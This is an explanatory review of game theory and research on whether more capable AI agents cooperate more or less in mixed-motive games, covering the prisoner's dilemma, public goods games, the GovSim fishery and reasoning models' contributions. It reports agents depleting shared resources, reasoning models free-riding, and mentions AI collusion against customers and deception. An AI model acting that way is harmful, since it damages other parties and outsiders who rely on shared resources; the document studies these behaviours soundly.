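# How the capability of AI agents relates to their cooperation in mixed-motive games

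## The games, the meaning of capability, and three expectations

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Fishers who share a lake, for example, all want the stock to survive, but each would like to take a little more than the others do. AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again, now play such games too, because people give them resources to share, prices to set and deals to negotiate. As these agents get better at their work, some researchers expect them to cooperate more, some expect them to cooperate less, and some think capability has little effect on cooperation.

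Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place mixed-motive games in the broad middle of a range. The range runs from games of pure common interest, where whatever is good for one player is good for all, to games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Machine learning research has nonetheless leaned towards games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers went to work on such games, compared with 2% in economics.

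This matters for any claim about capability, because "playing well" has a settled meaning only when the players' interests are fully opposed or fully aligned. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game of pure conflict guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Developers can therefore make a chess program stronger without knowing who it will play. In a mixed-motive game there is usually no such strategy. How well an agent does depends on what the others do, which may depend on what they expect from the agent.

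### One round: the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Silence is cooperation (with the other suspect) and testimony is defection. Here are the payoffs in points, A's first and B's second:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
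| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A more points in both cases. One action strictly dominates another when it gives a player a higher score whatever the other players choose, so defection strictly dominates cooperation for A. The same is true for B. If both players choose the dominant action, each gets 1 point, but each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

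Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Talking beforehand does not help if the players care only about their own points, because each does better by breaking any promise to cooperate.

The payoffs vary from study to study. The table above uses 5, 3, 1 and 0, Dafoe and colleagues use 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. The order of the payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets the most from exploiting a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least from being exploited. The game belongs to the wider class of social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all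 cooperate.

The public goods game creates the same conflict in a group. Four players hold 100 points each and decide how much to put into a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and splits it evenly among all four, including those who put in nothing. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 400 becomes 800 and each player leaves with 200. If one player keeps their 100 and the other three contribute everything, the pool of 300 becomes 600. Each player receives 150, and the free-rider, who kept 100, ends with 250. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 100.

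Keeping a point is the dominant choice. A point contributed to the pool becomes two, and each of the four players gets half a point back. The contributor therefore loses half a point regardless of what the others do, while the group gains one. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. If the multiplier here were five, each point would return 1.25 to its contributor, and a selfish player would contribute everything. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, which also returns half of each point to its contributor.

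In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who answers defection with defection hurts only the defector. But in a public goods game, a player who answers free-riding by withholding their own contribution hurts the loyal contributors as much as the free-rider. Some experiments therefore add costly punishment, which lets a player spend some of their own points to reduce the points of one chosen player. This creates a second temptation, to leave the punishing to others, because everybody benefits when free-riders are punished but only the punisher gives up points to do it.

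### Many rounds, and why the last one matters

Everything so far assumes that the players meet only once. If they will meet again, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs, so the best choice can change.

Suppose the same two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no fixed end. Each player values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. This fraction, called the discount factor, is close to 1 for a patient player and close to 0 for a player who cares little about future rounds. Suppose also that both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever.

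A player who keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round. The discounted total is

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

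$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The numerator is what a player gains today by defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. With δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the threat is too weak to deter defection. When δ is below one half, no harsher threat can sustain cooperation, because a player can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting.

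The same calculation again gives a threshold of 1/2 for the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, and 1/3 for those that Dafoe and colleagues use. In the four-player public goods game, if everyone stops contributing once one player free-rides, the threshold is (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), which is also 1/3.

This result has two limits that matter when interpreting experiments. First, repetition makes cooperation possible, but not the only reasonable outcome. If each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting forever is still the best reply. Second, under the threat of permanent defection, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, is less severe. Dafoe and colleagues credit it with being nice, forgiving, provocable and, above all, clear, so the other player can work out what it will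 do.

A known last round undoes all of this. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, no later round can reward cooperation, so the game is the one-round dilemma again and both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating now would earn no later reward and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, leads players who care only about their own points to defect in all ten rounds.

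The argument requires each player to know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation unravels completely only if there are at least as many layers of this knowledge as there are rounds in the game. A player who reasons through fewer layers may keep cooperating for a while and earn more as a result. This is one of the few direct theoretical reasons why better reasoning could do harm.

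What an experiment tells players about the number of rounds therefore matters too. Tewolde and colleagues hide the end by deciding at random after each round whether to play another. The continuation probability then acts as the discount factor, and a probability of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. In a summary, this design may look the same as one that announces ten rounds, but selfish players can sustain cooperation with the random ending and not with the announced one.

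### What "capability" means in the studies

Capability ordinarily means how well an agent performs tasks in general. No experiment measures this directly. Studies of cooperation use at least five proxies, and a result for one may not hold for another.

The oldest measure of capability is network size, the number of adjustable units or connections in the neural network that chooses the agent's actions. It suits small agents that learn a simple video game from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). A researcher can train a small and a large network in the same game with the same reward, so any difference in behaviour comes from size. Large language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots, also differ in size, but few researchers can afford to train two that differ only in size.

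For language models, the more common measure of capability is a benchmark score, which is the share of a standard set of test problems that the model solves. Most of these problems involve no other player. Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and identified only two on multi-agent systems, one of which was a set of knowledge tests on finance. So a high score shows that a model can write code or do mathematics, but not how well it understands an opponent.

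Other studies compare models with and without step-by-step reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Some models let the user switch this reasoning on and off, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

Memory, by contrast, may come from outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in how many past rounds the harness gives the model. Tit-for-tat needs a record of only the last round, and permanent defection needs only a record of whether anyone has ever defected. But an agent with no record of the past can't carry out either threat, however well it reasons.

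The last stand-in for capability is model generation, which means comparing a developer's newer models with its older ones. This comparison is the easiest to make but the hardest to interpret, because a new generation usually differs in size, training text, the method of rewarding good answers, and the rules about how the model should treat people. If the newer model cooperates less, any of these differences could be the reason.

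That last problem affects most comparisons between language models, including those by benchmark score. Developers raise a model's score by training it further, and the extra training may teach habits as well as skills. A model trained on thousands of problems that reward only the single best answer may have learned to look for the highest payoff in whatever it reads, including a public goods game. The problem is worse when comparing models from different companies, because the companies also differ in what conduct they train for. Switching reasoning on and off within one model removes much of the problem but not all of it, because the model was trained to write out its steps and may have picked up habits from that training that appear only when it reasons.

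The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates, is also an imperfect measure because it records actions but not motives. A weak model may contribute to the pool because it has misread the rules, and a stronger one may contribute less because it has understood them. An agent may also have a low rate because it meant to help but failed to carry out the task.

### Expectation one: more capable agents cooperate more

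The first expectation starts from the fact that cooperation is difficult. According to Dafoe and colleagues, cooperation draws on understanding of the world and of the other players, communication, the ability to make commitments, and institutions such as norms and contracts. Most of these are skills that agents can be better or worse at.

In one of their examples, two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C and would like a partner. The other is happy with either problem so long as they work on it together. If the second researcher does not know what the first prefers, the second may pick the wrong problem, and both lose. Neither is selfish, and better understanding would be enough to fix the failure. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a similar argument for foresight. An agent that cannot work out what follows from defecting today has no reason not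 to defect, while an agent that can may find that cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Agents that reason well might also discover a cooperative arrangement that nobody has tried, whereas agents that only learn from experience would have to find it by chance.

Commitment is the most promising part of the case because it works even in a single round. If one player can bind themselves to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates. People struggle to make such conditional promises believable, but this may be easier for software. Hammond and colleagues note that other agents could in principle read an agent's code before dealing with it, and that an AI system might credibly commit to erasing a secret, whereas a person cannot choose to forget one. External mediators and contracts can serve a similar purpose.

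But Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers should build cooperative skills on purpose, and they do not predict that cooperation will arise as a by-product of general capability. They say that no amount of better understanding or communication would solve the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant. The ability to make credible commitments can also help agents do harm. Hammond and colleagues observe that a ransomware attack works better when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data after payment. They are optimistic that general capability will reduce what they call miscoordination, in which agents that share exactly the same goal still get in each other's way. They expect this to ease as agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about others. That expectation is reasonable, but it concerns games of common interest,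 and they are much less hopeful about the mixed-motive games at issue here.

### Expectation two: more capable agents cooperate less

Here the argument runs through the dominant move. An agent that aims at its own payoff and understands the one-round dilemma will defect, and an agent that follows backward induction all the way will defect from the first of ten rounds. On this view some of the cooperation that weaker agents show is a mistake, and capability corrects it. Hammond and colleagues say that outcomes may get worse as general capabilities improve, both for conflict, their term for cooperation failure in mixed-motive games, and for collusion, which is cooperation among competitors at the expense of outsiders such as customers. (With collusion the worry is a cooperation rate that goes up.)

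Experiments with people offer some support for this. Dafoe and colleagues cite studies in which participants in public goods games contributed more when they had to decide under time pressure. This would fit the idea that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that defection occurs to them on reflection. Dafoe and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation, and whether more intelligent people cooperate less is a separate question. For language models, Tewolde and colleagues cite recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. They add that learning agents that each optimise their own reward in a one-round dilemma tend to end up defecting.

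Their own result fits less well. They tested six recent models in one-round social dilemmas, and all of them defected every time, regardless of size or whether they used reasoning. Because every model behaved the same way, the test cannot show how capability affects cooperation. Perhaps all six are capable enough to identify the dominant move. Any effect of capability would then have to appear among weaker models or in more complicated games.

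The bigger weakness of this expectation is that it assumes players count only their own points, which is what makes defection dominant. Suppose instead that player A values B's points as much as A's own. If B cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to A and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. If B defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperation is now dominant, and it remains so as long as A gives B's points more than two-thirds of the weight of A's own. A more capable agent with these preferences would see this sooner and cooperate more reliably.

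### Expectation three: capability and cooperative disposition are largely independent

If an agent's goals determine which move is dominant, then capability mainly affects how well the agent pursues whatever it is disposed to pursue. This view descends from the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. It holds that, in principle, almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's capabilities from its dispositions, such as vengefulness or a readiness to share, which may come from competition during training or from human text in the training data. The condition δ ≥ 1/2 also concerns a preference, since δ reflects how much an agent cares about the next round, and a very clever agent can still be very impatient.

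Hammond and colleagues' main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. Populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated in around 80–90% of cases throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60% and varied the most. Hammond and colleagues describe the models as similar in capability at the start and conclude that dispositions can matter a great deal. Their case would be stronger if they said which measure of capability they used. The three models also come from different companies and differ in too many ways to tell where their dispositions came from.

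The word "largely" matters in this expectation because, as Hammond and colleagues concede, dispositions and capabilities may not be fully independent. For example, an agent can become deceptive only after it has become able to deceive. Training can also make the two correlate without either causing the other. If the cheapest way to build a strong reasoner also rewards narrow self-interest, strong reasoners will cooperate less, but only as long as developers build them that way.

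The three expectations predict different experimental results. If capable agents defect because they have found the dominant move, they should defect less when the game repeats without a known end, and they should have no reason to withhold help that doesn't lower their own payoff. If foresight makes them cooperate, the improvement should appear in long games and disappear when the agents know which round is last. If cooperation depends mostly on disposition, models of similar ability from different developers should differ widely in the same game, and a one-sentence instruction about what to care about should change the cooperation rate more than a step up in capability does.

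## Agents harvesting shared resources: Gathering, Wolfpack and the GovSim fishery

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compared agents with small and large neural networks in two simple video games. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In 2024 another group gave language models a shared fishery to manage in GovSim, and most of the models emptied it almost at once. Several groups have since rerun the fishery with newer models, and part of the original result no longer holds.

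### Learning by trial and reward

The agents in the 2017 experiment start out knowing nothing about their game. At each step an agent sees the part of the map in front of it and picks one of eight actions, such as stepping left, turning or firing a beam. Its neural network gives each action a number Q, which estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. After acting, the agent receives a reward r, sees the new situation s′, and corrects its estimate for the action a that it took in the old situation s:

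$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here γ is the discount factor (0.99 per step by default) and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose an agent expected 5 points from stepping left. It gets 1 point for an apple and now expects 6 more from its best next action. The updated total is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the estimate moves from 5 towards 6.94. Early in training, the agent acts entirely at random so that it tries everything. By the end, it picks the action with the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

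Each agent treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about what the other is thinking. An agent can learn from experience that shooting tends to increase its reward, but it cannot work out that shooting now will provoke retaliation later. The argument for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on players anticipating such retaliation.

### The rules of Gathering and Wolfpack

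In Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives 1 point and grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player who takes two hits leaves the game for a set time. Hits don't change either player's score, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues treated shooting as defection and measured it by how often an agent fired, relative to the time both players were on the map.

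In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. Hunting alone counts as defection, measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. This is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

Neither game offers a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, so Leibo and colleagues had to check whether they were social dilemmas. For Gathering, they paired peaceful agents, trained with plenty of apples and short removals, and aggressive agents, trained with few apples and long removals, in every combination. They then averaged the scores to produce two-by-two payoff tables. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent facing a shooter does better by shooting too,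 because two shooters take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing a shooter gets none. The same procedure in Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas and also milder dilemmas, in which the only reason to defect is either greed or fear of an uncooperative partner.

### Scarcity, network size and patience

After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be further from the prey and still receive the reward.

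Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) added in a post for general readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that the difference in Gathering appeared at every level of scarcity they tried.

Their explanation is that a larger network can learn whichever policy is harder. In Gathering the harder policy is defection, because shooting requires an agent to aim at a moving rival, while collecting apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack the harder policy is cooperation, because a wolf has to find its partner and hunt alongside it, or find the prey and wait. If this is right, capability has no fixed effect on cooperation even among agents that care only about their own reward. The three expectations don't quite cover this case, because they concern whether an agent sees a reason to cooperate or wants to,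 not how hard it is to cooperate.

The explanation is plausible, but the 2017 experiments did not test it separately. A direct test would change the difficulty but not the payoffs. For example, a much wider beam would make aiming easy, and if the explanation is right, the gap between small and large networks in Gathering should shrink. The measure also counts shots, not hits. An agent with poor aim may fire more often than one with good aim, so a high firing rate is not clear evidence of having learned the harder skill. The gap at every level of scarcity does not fit the explanation quite as well either, since one might expect a better learner to shoot less where apples are plentiful and shooting gains little.

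Two other results from the same experiments complicate the idea that "more capable" means one thing here. The first concerns patience. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience is what makes cooperation possible. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this happens because shooting pays off only later, in the apples that the shooter collects while the rival is away. A patient agent gives that delayed reward more weight, and no threat of lasting retaliation weighs against it. (When apples grew back fast enough, even patient agents did not learn to shoot.)

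Each agent learns from a stored batch of recent play, and agents with a larger batch defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other player helps more with dodging than with aiming in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack. So in Gathering, a bigger network raised defection and a larger batch lowered it, although both changes could be considered increases in capability.

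### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. It studies the problem using language models that can talk, instead of small trained networks. Five copies of the same model play fishers who share a lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each ton caught earns the fisher $1,000. The rules give each fisher the goal of maximising their own long-run income.

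At the start of each month, every fisher privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the simulation removes all five catches at once. It then reveals who caught what, and the fishers can discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the rules refer only to "many months", so the fishers cannot reason backwards from a known last round.

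If each fisher takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double to 100, and this can go on forever. After 12 months each fisher has 120 tons. If each takes 12 tons, the group catches only 10 tons more per month, but the lake runs out in the third month:

| Month | Stock at start | Group's catch | Left in lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
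| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each fisher ends with 32 tons. If the group empties the lake in the first month, the average is 20.

Suppose every fisher takes 10 tons except one, who takes 11. The lake then starts the next month at 98 tons instead of 100. If the group restores the stock immediately by catching 48 tons instead of 50, each fisher gives up 0.4 tons, and the cheater is still 0.6 tons ahead. If the group never restores it, the safe catch stays at 49 tons and each fisher loses 0.2 tons a month, which cancels the cheater's extra ton after five months. A selfish fisher is therefore tempted to overfish, but also has a reason to hold back if it looks far enough ahead. A fisher who empties the lake in the first month, while the other four take 10 tons each, gets 60 tons, half of what it would get from 12 months of restraint.

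All this assumes that the others also hold back. A fisher who expects the rest to empty the lake this month does best to catch as much as they can. The fishers make their first catch before they can talk to each other, so they have to guess what the others will do.

### Which models kept the lake alive

Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and two other versions with the same arithmetic, one where shepherds share a pasture and one where factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Their results cover 16 models (15 according to the paper's text), with five runs per model in each version. For seven of these models, the table below gives the average number of months the resource lasted and the share of each model's 15 runs that reached month 12.

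| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Runs reaching month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The stronger models generally cooperated more. Only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the lake from collapsing in every fishery run. Eleven of the 16 models did not reach month 12 in any version, and most of those emptied the resource in the first month.

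A group could survive and still catch much less than the lake could sustain. GPT-4o's fishers averaged 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's averaged 109.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. To check this, they gave the models four sets of 150 short problems outside the game. Accuracy on the set about the basic workings of the simulation accounted for 69% of the variation between models in survival time. Two other sets asked for the largest catch that would not shrink the stock. Accuracy accounted for 76% of the variation on the set that stated that everyone harvests equally, and 82% on the set where the model had to form its own belief about the others.

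The fourth set, which asked a model to choose its own catch without a group, was the best predictor, at 92%. But this task is nearly the same as the game, and a greedy model would fail it just as a confused one would. The two sets on the largest safe catch are better evidence because the right answer doesn't depend on how greedy the model is. Even so, the models differ in much more than arithmetic, and because so many of them survived only one month, a few strong models largely determine these correlations.

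The table also gives reason not to rank models by a single level of ability. Claude 3 Opus lasted longest in the pasture scenario but failed in the first month of the river scenario. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run, yet its pasture collapsed in two months every time. Piatti and colleagues note that the fishery involves one quantity, fish, while the other scenarios involve two, such as sheep and grass. This may explain why the fishery was easier overall, but not why the two models rank differently in different scenarios.

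When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four most successful models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. The agents' goals also mattered with ability held constant. In another test with five GPT-4o agents, one joined after three months with instructions to care only about its own profit and not about whether any fish remained. The share of runs that reached month 12 fell from 53% to 33%.

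### "What if everybody did that?"

Universalisation is a moral test that asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A fisher applying it would see that the fish stock collapses if all five fishers take as much as they can. Piatti and colleagues added a line based on this idea to each agent's memory and reran the simulations. Survival rose by four months on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku went from depleting the stock in the first month to sustaining it in every run.

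However, the added line stated that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specific amount, such as 10 widgets per factory owner in the pollution version. It therefore gave the agents the result of the calculation they had been failing to make, instead of asking them the question.

Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of prompt to separate the effect of the number from that of the moral idea. They found that the improvement came mainly from the number, and that prompts with an explicit figure consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination between language models, leaves the line out of its version of GovSim on the ground that it would supply the reasoning that a coordination method is meant to produce.

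This weakens the claim that moral reasoning saved the lake. Many of the models that had failed respected the limit once they knew it, though nothing forced them to. This is some evidence that they had failed more from not working out the limit than from being unwilling to respect it. But language models are trained to follow instructions, and a number in the prompt can work as an instruction even when it is phrased as a fact. The added line also didn't help some models, such as Llama-3-70B, which still exhausted the pasture in the first month.

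### What the reruns found

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each one three times. All eight passed or failed as they had in 2024. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3, a large model, sustained the fishery for all 12 months and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per fisher. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the fishery collapsed in the first month, but it lasted all 12 months once the model was given the line stating the safe catch.

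Smaller models can also sustain the resource, contrary to the earlier claim that only the largest could. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so. It has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama-3-70B, and was trained with the help of a larger reasoning model. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size, and that older models needed explicit limits much more than newer ones did. Cooperation is therefore still linked to capability, but size is a poor measure of capability. However, later models may have been trained on the prompts and results that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024.

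Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one lake, which better tests why the weak ones fail. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the fish lasted all 12 months. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini, they lasted 6.3 months on average, and with two and three, they ran out after the first month. In the groups that got past the first month, GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first catch, heard the others propose a limit, and then cut back. In one published conversation, it explained its 20 tons as an attempt to get ahead and agreed to 10 if everyone else did the same. It could keep to a sustainable limit but did not find one by itself. Strong partners did not always prevent collapse, as four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini ran out of fish after 3.7 months on average.

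Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that weak models fail simply because they can't do the arithmetic. They replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the residents must spend effort removing it, which they describe as a mathematically equivalent problem. Nearly all the models now lasted 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which had both depleted the lake in the first month. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The agents also discussed rotas, which they never did in the fishery, and the researchers suspect that the models learned this from human writing about household chores. If so, GovSim partly measures whether a model already knows a routine for the situation.

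*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) separates goodwill from competence more directly, using a different simulation in which prompts made the agents either altruistic or selfish. In a harsh environment, the smaller models collapsed early with either prompt. In a rich environment, smaller models often survived longer when they were selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

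Later variants change the game. GovSim gives every agent the same role and harvesting rights, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a version in which one agent may seize whatever remains in the pool. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and small versions of GPT-5.4, in a lake that by design cannot feed everyone, so its scores are not evidence of how the same models would manage the 2024 lake. In that study, GPT-5.4 Nano kept about as many agents alive as the larger GPT-5.4 Mini (1.6 and 1.4 on average), with wide margins of error on both.

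The fishery is the clearest case so far of capability and cooperation rising together, and its payoffs may be part of the reason. Overfishing reduces a fisher's own catch within months, so better foresight gives even a selfish agent a reason to fish less. Where the individual's interest and the group's are further apart, better foresight might make agents less cooperative. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

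## Reasoning models in public goods games

In a public goods game, unlike in the fishery, a selfish agent loses nothing by free-riding unless the other players respond. Two studies from 2025 used such games to test whether models that reason step by step cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to the common pool in 96% of trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20%. Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of agents play 15 rounds in which they could punish and reward each other, and contributions from o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, eventually fell to zero.

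Both studies conclude that better reasoning does not lead to more cooperation. Their results support this conclusion more strongly than they support the claim that reasoning makes models selfish.

### Six games and two kinds of evidence

Li and Shirado adapted six games from experiments with people. Three of them ask whether a player will give something up for others:

- In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The partner has no move.
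- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players have 100 points each and either keep them or give them all to the other, who receives double. Both end with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep. A player who keeps while the other gives ends with 300.
- The public goods game has the same four players and doubling pool as the earlier example, except that each player must contribute everything or nothing.

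The other three are about costly punishment:

- In the ultimatum game, a partner proposes how to split 100 points, and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. A lower offer leaves both with nothing, so a high minimum counts as punishing unfairness.
- In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing in return. It can pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner.
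- In third-party punishment, the price is the same, but the offender took points from someone else.

The prompts described the rules and stated that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. They did not tell the models what to aim for.

In one experiment with these games, Li and Shirado kept the model fixed (GPT-4o) and changed only how it arrived at its answer. This isolates the effect of reasoning, but only for one model in one game, and for reasoning that comes from the prompt. In another experiment, they compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. This covers models as people use them, but most of the pairs also differ in their training.

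### Adding steps to GPT-4o

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o for a fixed number of steps and ran the public goods game 100 times for each number. With a single step, the model contributed in 96% of trials. The rate was about 60% lower with five or six steps and fell only slightly further, to 33%, with 15 steps.

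In one run with five steps, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and then considered uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt does not mention self-interest. The model added that goal itself and correctly concluded from it that it should keep its points.

In the other technique, reflection, GPT-4o answered once and then received a second prompt to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. Li and Shirado give this prompt in the first version of their paper. Reflection lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

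The reflection result is the weaker of the two. A request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and when a model cooperates 96% of the time, almost any change of answer will be a switch to defection. Repeating the test with a model that usually defects would help show whether reflection can also increase cooperation. The chain-of-thought result is harder to explain this way. If the extra text had only made the choice more random, the cooperation rate should have ended up near 50%, but it fell well below that.

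### The same games with and without reasoning

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of each game with five pairs of models. Here are the results for the three cooperation games, with the non-reasoning version first in each cell:

| Pair | Dictator game: points given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | Public goods game: cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
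| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 50 → 10 | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair of models and every game. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in every case except DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where even the non-reasoning version, V3, almost never cooperated.

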